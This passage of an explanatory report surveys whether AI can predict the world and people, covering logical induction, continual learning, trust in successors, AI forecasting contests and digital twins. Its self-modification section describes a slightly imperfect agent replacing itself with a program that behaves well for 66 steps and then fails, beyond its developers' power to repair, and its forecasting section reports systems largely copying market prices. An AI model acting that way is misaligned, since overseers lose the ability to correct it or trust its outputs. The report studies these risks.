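For a series of statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", where n is very large, the prices approach 10 cents if no efficient method predicts these digits. If they stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and gain an average of 5 cents on each, provided that it limited how many it had outstanding at once. Once the theorem prover works out a digit, the price of its statement goes to $1 if the digit is a 7 and to zero otherwise.

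The market also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and its first run takes a day, its second 10 days, its third 100 days and so on. For large enough n, the market will be nearly certain by day n that the nth output is one of these three numbers, and its prices for the three will add up to about a dollar, even though the run may not finish until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

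The theory's weak point is that its guarantees hold only "eventually." It doesn't give the length of the wait, and no computable rule could. Suppose a rule gave, for every provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, and likewise for every other level below a dollar. One could then test whether a statement was provable by running the market past those days to see if the price was ever too low, while also searching for a proof. One of the two searches would always finish, so this procedure would decide whether any given statement is provable. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this.

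The guarantees also hold if the market's prices are wrong on any finite number of days. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still count as a logical inductor. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on the day a planner has to act.

A user also cannot direct the logical induction algorithm to a particular conjecture, so someone who wants a better estimate for one has to wait while the algorithm works on everything at once. The controller in Dahal and colleagues' agent can direct its effort, choosing the next computation by its likely value to the task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and say they do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's theory of learning, which nobody can run either but which shows what good prediction would look like. Logical induction similarly provides a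 standard to aim at, but it does not help someone decide when to leave for the station.

### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have approached the same gap in size more practically. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to an announcement of an earlier talk by Javed, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), such an agent cannot represent the best policy, let alone find it.

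If that is so, an agent may need to keep learning even in a world that never changes. Suppose the delay at a bridge rises every morning from 10 minutes to 50, one minute at a time, and an agent has room to remember only one number. If it settles on the best fixed number, 30, it will be wrong by 10 minutes on average, but it can reduce the error to about one minute by continually replacing the number with the latest delay. An agent with enough memory for the whole pattern could learn it once and stop.

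The dispute is therefore over how much of the world fits into a large model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Javed and Sutton's view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, also from 2024, which holds that models converge on the same description of reality as they grow larger and learn from more varied data. If so, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation could act in the real world without further training. The two hypotheses seem easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because large models could agree on the world's broad structure while all omitting most of its details.

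Sutton and Javed see no such prospect for simulators. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### An agent inside a universal computer

Researchers usually imitate a big world by limiting the agent artificially, for example by capping its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps are arbitrary and rule out making the agent larger, which has been a main source of progress in AI. In their theory, the agent is limited because it is inside the world it has to reason about.

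Conway's Game of Life is an example of a world that can contain an agent reasoning about it. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. A suitable pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of the grid can be an agent. The cells inside the patch hold its memory, and those around the edge carry observations in and actions out. The agent is an automaton, a machine that updates its internal state and produces an output each time it receives an input.

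The agent occupies a finite patch of an endless grid, so the world is always bigger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that no such agent can produce every behaviour. For example, an agent with ten cells of memory has 1,024 possible internal states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Adding an eleventh cell only raises the limit to 2,048 steps.

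A limited memory alone does not show that an agent has to keep learning. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20°C may do as well as possible with a fixed rule. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give their agent a special goal, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future, given the past)

K is the length of the shortest program that would generate the agent's future inputs and outputs, and interactivity is how much knowing the past reduces K. If the future is 1,000 bits, all zeros, a very short program generates it with or without the past, so interactivity is close to 0. If the bits are random, the program is about 1,000 bits long either way, and interactivity is again close to 0. If they look random but repeat the previous 1,000 bits, the past shortens the program from about 1,000 bits to a few, so interactivity is nearly 1,000. The agent therefore scores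 well by behaving in ways that are complicated but predictable from its own experience.

Since K is uncomputable, the agent uses an estimate. Its score is the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen copy of itself and its own errors as it continues to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent with this goal is always limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

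The second half of that theorem is true by definition, because an agent that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so the difference between them is zero. The theorem shows that one goal rewards endless learning, but it doesn't show that an agent running a factory or trying to win over a town council must keep learning too. The bridge example suggests why such an agent often should.

The experiments tested whether neural networks can keep learning in this way. The agent observed only its own actions, so it had to keep producing new behaviour that it could not yet predict but could learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions. One was linear, with each layer only adding up weighted inputs. The other also set negative values to zero between layers, a common nonlinear step called ReLU that lets a network represent far more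 complicated functions.

The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score greatly, while widening them helped only slightly. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training.

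The part of the agent that made predictions was linear in both cases, which may have favoured linear behaviour. The task was also artificial and had no outside world. The result is a warning that greater capacity does not guarantee the ability to keep learning, but it is weak evidence about large language models, which can adapt to what they read during a task even when their weights stay fixed.

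### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent that learns will change after it makes a plan. It may also build a successor or hand over its work to a more capable system. In each case, the agent making the plan has to rely on later choices that it can't predict in detail. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that an author cannot write a realistic character much cleverer than himself.

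If an agent could work out every choice its successor would make, it could make those choices itself and would not need the successor's thinking. An agent with a useful successor is therefore uncertain about what the successor will choose. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as the successor's goals and record, much as Yudkowsky could expect Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves.

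Standard decision theory cannot represent such trust because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent that knew its successor would choose perfectly would therefore also know what the successor would choose. Attempts to drop this assumption have run into two problems.

An agent may demand too much proof before it hands control to a successor. Suppose it must first prove that the successor's actions will be good, and the successor takes only actions it has proved to be good. The agent then has to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, this means proving that whatever the agent itself can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about every statement can prove every statement, including that 1 = 2.

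The opposite mistake is to trust the future self without reason. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it reasons that it will press the button later and so doesn't need to do it today, and as a result it never presses it.

Logical inductors avoid part of the problem because they use probabilities instead of proofs. In the long run, if a logical inductor learns that its future self will give a statement a probability of at least 80 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 80 per cent or more. It can therefore trust its future self's beliefs, but an agent that hands over control also needs to trust its successor's goals. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote, the formal results covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as satisficers, which accept any plan above a fixed standard.

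The successor also faces a problem, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to helping a toddler get what he wants. The toddler's wishes may depend on a picture of the world that makes no sense, and the helper could make him seem to want almost anything by choosing the questions carefully.

### When self-modification goes wrong

An agent that can rewrite its own program chooses its successor at every step. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that this ability does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that judges every change by its present goals, because it would never choose a version of itself that served those goals less well.

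*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four ways the agent can be slightly imperfect. The agent may make slightly worse choices than the best available, have slightly wrong goals, have a slightly wrong world model, or care too little about the future. Only the first of these can make the agent deteriorate exponentially.

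The reason is discounting. Let γ again be the weight of a reward one step later, with at most 1 point to gain per step. Suppose that at the start, the agent's choices are within ε of the best possible total. A loss of δ that begins t steps later counts for only γ^t × δ now, so the agent may accept it whenever γ^t × δ is at most ε. The later loss can therefore be as large as

δ = ε/γ^t

up to everything there is to lose. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss grows as follows.

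| Steps after the start | Largest possible loss (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.10 |
| 44 | 1.0 |
| 66 | 10 |

For example, the agent could replace itself with a program that behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then does everything wrong. From the agent's present point of view, the switch loses less than a hundredth of a point, which is within its margin of error. When the errors begin, the original program, which would have rejected those actions, is no longer running.

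The other three imperfections do not get worse with time, because the agent still chooses perfectly given its own beliefs and preferences, and so rejects any successor that looks worse to it. With the same γ, an agent that misjudges the reward at each step by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2 points. An agent whose world model is off by up to 0.01 on the probability of its next observation loses at most about 1.7. An impatient agent, which uses a γ of 0.9 when it should use 0.95, may lose about 8.5 points out of a possible 20, because it prefers a few good steps now to an endless run of them later.

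These figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues showed that some agents come close to them, but did not show that a typical agent would. They assumed that an agent can completely rewrite itself at any moment. In their model, the agent's program is outside the environment, as in Alexei's case, and the agent changes it through special actions. An agent whose errors were usually much smaller than ε might deteriorate far more slowly.

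How much the loss matters also depends on how the agent's developers value the future. If they discounted it exactly as the agent does, they would agree that the loss was only 0.01. The danger arises when they care about the distant future but have the agent discount it because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. In the model, they cannot step in and repair the agent after it has changed, and Tětek and colleagues take their result as a further reason to study how people could keep that ability.

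## How well AI forecasts events

The claim that an AI could forecast events better than people is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can record probabilities from both now and score them later. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Since then, the best AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters but have not clearly outperformed them.

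### Scoring a probability

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

| Event | Result | Bold forecast | Squared error | Cautious forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
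| A | Happened | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B | Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| C | Did not happen | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.17 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events but has the worse score, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. With so few events, the result is mostly luck, so serious comparisons need a hundred questions or more.

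A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25. Some researchers convert a Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which that forecaster scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. When the test began, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *ForecastBench* that superforecasters did significantly better than the AI models of the time.

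*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the 500 questions that the institute sets every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from published statistics, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

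The superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered entirely different ones, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that on the 57 market questions whose results had come in, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. For dataset questions, the institute uses a statistical model to compare the superforecasters with today's systems through older AI systems that answered some of the same questions as each.

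In October 2025 the best AI model had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41 per cent of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

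Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the superforecasters had an index of 68.9 and the best AI had 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

Cassi's system works in stages.

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current information and filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
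3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

This process does not require a detailed simulation of any person. Its main advantage may be how much the AI can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. Reading such sources can reduce error that a forecaster with only English-language news cannot reduce.

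### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus compares people and machines more directly, because both answer the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions Metaculus had set for 173 bots. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It then combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered.

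For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual result / probability the professionals gave to it)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals forecast equally well. At a score of −20, if the professionals had given a 60 per cent probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots would have given it 49 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) contains the whole series.

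| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is equivalent to 59.8 per cent against 60. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). But the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could still have a real lead equivalent to 60 per cent against 56 or 57.

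In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots vary widely in quality. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete individually on about 50 questions each season. Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that people took the first two places in spring and a bot from Preseen came third. Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer contest, but de Neufville found that a bot was leading on 20 August and that bots held five of the top ten places. Luck has a large effect on who wins because there are so few questions, and de Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches.

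### Whether the comparison is fair

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it objects that the institute compares improving machines with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people also hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams forecast better than individuals. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and, Harford reports, was still gathering human forecasts in mid-October.

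The complaint about an old baseline largely doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals make new forecasts every season. Combining ten people's forecasts also captures some of the advantage of a team. The professionals' lead has nearly disappeared in these contests too, so the ForecastBench result is unlikely to be only a product of the adjustment.

Good Judgment also argues that many questions depend more on looking up data than on judgement. This is plainly true of the dataset questions, and the institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on them. Some of the market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The spring results from Metaculus are consistent with this objection. The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0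 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, though.

A more serious worry is that AI systems may be copying human forecasts. Systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard receive a recent market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse.

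Cassi's system scored higher on market questions than it would have by copying market prices. According to Dominus, a forecaster who repeated the price shown would have an index of 70.9 on these questions, and one who looked up a newer price on the day the forecast was due would have 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market prices, scored 75.6. Both seem to have improved on the market prices, though with so many entries, one or two could beat the market by luck.

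Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did about as well as the market at forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to its output, the system relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for instance, they were certain of a rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. For a single correct forecast, a probability of 100 rather than 92 per cent improves the Brier score by only 0.006, so Good Judgment's claim depends on the whole record.

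The tests also provide little evidence about how well AI forecasts the distant future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) notes that questions with known results disproportionately have the shortest horizons. In the Metaculus spring contest, every question covered events between January and May. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they answered 7 and 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts may be wrong in the same way.

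Human and AI forecasters sometimes make the same mistakes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI had solved one by late November.

### From forecasts to decisions

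Even an excellent forecast of what will happen can be of little help to someone choosing what to do. A traveller deciding when to leave for a train needs to know her chance of catching it if she leaves at 8:00 and her chance if she leaves at 8:20. A single probability that she will catch it does not tell her when to leave. De Neufville similarly criticises forecasting contests because they usually produce one number, while a decision-maker needs to compare many possibilities.

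A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event Y if some other event or action X occurs, written P(Y | X). But this may be the wrong number for a planner. Suppose a company applied to build factories in 100 towns and offered to pay for a new road in half of them. Some councils were friendly to the plan and others hostile. These invented figures show the results.

| Councils | Approvals with a road offer | Approvals without an offer |
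|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Hostile | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All | 21 of 50 (42%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Offering a road raised the chance of approval by 10 percentage points with both kinds of council. But the company mostly made offers where it expected trouble, so if we know nothing else about the next town, the conditional forecast of approval is 42 per cent with an offer and 68 per cent without one. A planner who relied on those forecasts would never offer a road, because offers would seem to reduce the chance of approval.

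The planner needs a causal forecast, which statisticians write as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. If the company offered a road to all 100 councils, 60 would approve, compared with 50 if it offered none.

Real causes are harder to separate than those in this table. According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested asking an AI for many conditional forecasts that also specify other relevant facts, such as whether the council is hostile. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast. Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for a single forecast, so all 1,024 would cost about $8,200 at that price. The method can still go wrong if it leaves out a fact that influenced both the choice and the result.

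FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use one tool when the condition is a fact about the world and another when it is a choice they control.

AI's success at ordinary forecasting has not automatically carried over to conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a conditional. The researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement as models become more capable. As of November 2026, they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and they were preparing a better test.

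### Replaying a world with one change

Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. If the company offers a road and the council approves the factory, nobody can see what would have happened without the offer. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight one another.

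1. They run a game to turn 60 and save it.
2. They write a report on the state of the world, with tables, maps and a history of events.
3. An AI model reads the report and forecasts what the world will be like on later turns, for example whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities on turn 240.
4. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. In one experiment they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.
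5. They tell the model about the change and ask it to forecast again.
6. They let the altered game continue and score the forecasts against it.

The first trials tested nine models. For both changes, every model's new forecasts were on average closer to what happened in the altered game than its original ones. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 with no condition to 0.360 when the condition was the real change of government. With a meaningless condition, it was 0.165. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not just to the word "if". The result also suggests that a model can adjust its forecasts in response to an important change and still misjudge the effects.

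Ordinary forecasts in the game quickly became less accurate for more distant events. The nine models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. They would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent. They also underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. In the longest-range forecasts, when a model gave a 10 per cent chance that a civilisation's treasury would fall below a certain level, it did so about half the time.

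People may forecast no better than AI. In a small trial, ten non-expert volunteers predicted numbers of cities and technologies and amounts of gold. Even their combined forecasts did not beat a guess that treated every range of values as equally likely.

Most of these models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The game is also simpler than the real world, and its computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules. A model that learned to forecast them well might still fail to forecast people who change their plans.

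### A ceiling or a passing stage

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no careful comparison shows AI meaningfully ahead of the best human forecasters. But any machine that improves from below human level to far above it must be roughly equal to humans for a time, so the 2026 results fit either a permanent ceiling or a brief period of equality before AI moves ahead.

It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much of the forecasters' error was avoidable. The superforecasters' index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. If every question had a true probability of either 89 or 11 per cent, a forecaster who knew those probabilities exactly would get about the same score, so none of the error would be avoidable. Much of it would be avoidable if the evidence supported probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

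Some evidence suggests that forecasting errors are partly avoidable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes an AI system that did worse than prediction markets on a set of difficult questions. But combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone, so the price was not as accurate as it could have been. Combining forecasts can help when they have different errors. If the true probability is 70 per cent, the market price implies 60 and the AI forecasts 85, then the AI is further off, but their average of 72.5 is closer than either. Forecasts of AI progress that are too low year after year also contain avoidable error, because forecasters could have improved them by raising them.

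Neither finding shows how much improvement is possible. People might be very close to the limit of what can be predicted about elections, but far from it on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitical events, while the tests also include questions on finance, sport and climate records. Results for the geopolitical questions alone would therefore be the most relevant.

The next few years should help show which of the two explanations is right. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the bots' improvement at about 0.9 Metaculus points a month. If that continues, they will be roughly 11 points ahead of the professionals a year from now, well outside the summer contest's margin of error. A lead that large over several seasons, against human teams that discuss and update their forecasts, would refute the prediction. If the bots instead stay roughly level with the professionals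 for years while AI models keep improving at other tasks, a ceiling will look much more likely. Detecting a small lead would require larger contests. The spring contest's 99 questions left a margin of error of 3.6 points, and halving it would take about 400 questions.

AI systems may also plateau near human accuracy if they rely on market prices that reflect human opinion, even though better forecasts are possible. Testing this requires questions that no market or public forecast covers.

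Metaculus's professional forecasters use language models themselves, according to its review *AI forecasting in 2026*. The review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. A long series of draws between professionals and bots might therefore mean only that both were using the same AI, unless the organisers limited the professionals to the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

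Lee and colleagues propose measuring irreducible error directly in Freeciv by running the same saved game many times with different random numbers. If a civilisation survives in 700 of 1,000 runs, its true chance of survival from that position is within about three percentage points of 70 per cent. Any larger gap between a forecast and 70 per cent is avoidable error. Researchers could repeat this for many positions to see whether human and machine forecasts stop improving when they reach the true probabilities or well before.

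## How well AI predicts individual people

The strongest form of the disputed claim holds that an AI could simulate particular people in detail. This goes beyond predicting an election, which forecasters can do without modeling any particular voter. An AI could attempt such a simulation by copying the physical workings of someone's brain, or by learning to imitate her from records of what she and other people have said and done.

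### Copying a brain

Nobody knows how much computing power a working copy of a human brain would take, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail affects behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives estimates for several levels of detail, based on the number of parts in the model, the number of calculations each part needs at every step, and the number of steps per second. For example, a model of 10^13 connections between groups of neurons, with one calculation per connection at each step and 100 steps per second, takes 10^15 operations per second.

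| What the copy includes | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons that fire or stay silent | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| The chemicals of each cell's metabolism | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 |

AI Impacts lists estimates as low as 10^11, which John von Neumann proposed in 1958. In an informal poll by Sandberg and Bostrom, most experts expected the answer to be between 10^18 and 10^25.

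*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips could in theory carry out about 10^20 low-precision operations a second. That is 100 times what the model of individual neurons needs, but only a hundredth of what the next level of detail needs. The report's simplified estimates leave out the lasting changes in connections that let a brain form memories, so a copy of a councillor built that way could not form a new memory of the meeting it was supposed to predict.

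Lack of data is a more immediate obstacle than lack of computing power. To map a brain's wiring, researchers have to preserve the brain after death and cut it into slices thinner than a thousandth of a millimetre, so the method cannot help an AI predict a living person. The wiring also does not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have known the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviours.

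### Chaos in the brain

Heninger argues that even a perfect scan of a person's brain would not be enough to predict their behavior, because some of the brain's activity is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time typically under a second. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites measurements in which small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one network of guinea pig neurons and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in human brains during epileptic seizures.

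Heninger concludes that where a brain is chaotic, the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. The exact time depends on the size of the initial error and how fast it grows. An error of one part in a million needs about 20 doublings to become as large as the brain activity being copied. That takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate, so at either rate the copy would stop matching a councillor's brain long before a meeting ended.

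It is less clear how much of ordinary thought is chaotic. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. Brains can also switch between chaotic and regular activity. In rabbits, the neurons that process smell normally fire chaotically, but they settle into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, with a different rhythm for each smell. A familiar stimulus can thus produce a predictable response in an otherwise chaotic system.

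The size of the effect on behaviour also depends on what happens between atoms and whole brains. If each level amplifies errors from the one below, the random motion of atoms could eventually change what a person says. If the errors average out at some level, such as single neurons, a model could ignore everything below it. AI Impacts considers it likely that an unbroken chain of amplification exists in some parts of the brain at some times, but accepts that human behaviour is clearly not unpredictable in general. For example, most people who say they will come to work tomorrow do so.

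Defenders of brain emulation reply that a copy need not match the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that it behave within the range expected of the original given the same noise. An AI with such a copy could run it 100 times with slightly different starting conditions, as in ensemble weather forecasting. If the copy accepted an offer in 70 runs, the AI would estimate a 70 per cent chance that the person would accept. This method would fail if small differences changed the odds themselves, which Heninger thinks can happen.

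An AI planner may not need a copy of a person's brain to predict what that person will do. A councillor's voting record, for example, may be a better guide to whether she will vote yes than the state of her neurons. AI Impacts compares this with weather, where historical averages give better long-range forecasts than a detailed simulation. Chaos rules out the most literal version of the claim, but it leaves open how well an AI could predict people from their past behaviour.

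### Building and scoring a digital twin

A digital twin is a model built to answer or act as one particular person would. Most current twins are ordinary language models prompted with a long description of the person.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used public data set for testing how well AI predicts individual people. In three rounds, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, which covered their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences and included classic experiments on biases in judgement. In a fourth round, they answered 88 of the questions again.

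1. The researchers set aside each person's answers to those 88 questions.
2. They put the person's other answers into the prompt of a language model.
3. They asked the model to answer the 88 questions as that person.
4. They compared its answers with the person's original ones.

A yes-or-no answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. On a numerical scale, a near miss earns partial credit:

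accuracy = 1 − (size of the error / length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 out of a possible 6 and scores 0.83.

The twins' average accuracy was 71.7 per cent. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers scored the fourth round in the same way and got 81.7 per cent. The twins were therefore about 88 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. Random answers scored 59.2 per cent, so the twins closed only a little over half of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

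The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. One of the failures concerned a vaccine that had a 5 per cent chance of killing the patient but prevented a flu that had a 10 per cent chance of doing so. About 45 per cent of people refused it, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. Another experiment tested whether an irrelevant number would distort guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. It had no effect on the twins, because 98.8 per cent of them gave the correct answer, 54.

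Other models have done about as well. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six on the same data and found accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. The models differed much more in how many effects they reproduced, from 5 to 11 out of 16. The model that reproduced 11 was not the most accurate at predicting individuals.

### Accurate answers from a model that barely knows the person

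A digital twin can score well by giving answers that would suit almost anyone. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, checked for this in 19 new studies with 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500. They recorded 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and varied how much the model knew about each person.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
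|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving an AI two and a half hours of a person's answers raised its accuracy in predicting that person by 0.014 compared with giving it no information about them, and by an insignificant 0.002 compared with giving it 14 basic facts.

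The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that also gave higher answers. It would be 1 if the twins' answers rose in exact proportion to people's, and 0 if there were no relationship. At a correlation of 0.197, the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers.

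Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose one person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and another rates his at 4. A model given only their backgrounds predicts 3 for both, missing each rating by one point. A model given their full histories predicts 3 and 5. It also misses each rating by one point, but its predictions correctly show that he feels less in control than she does.

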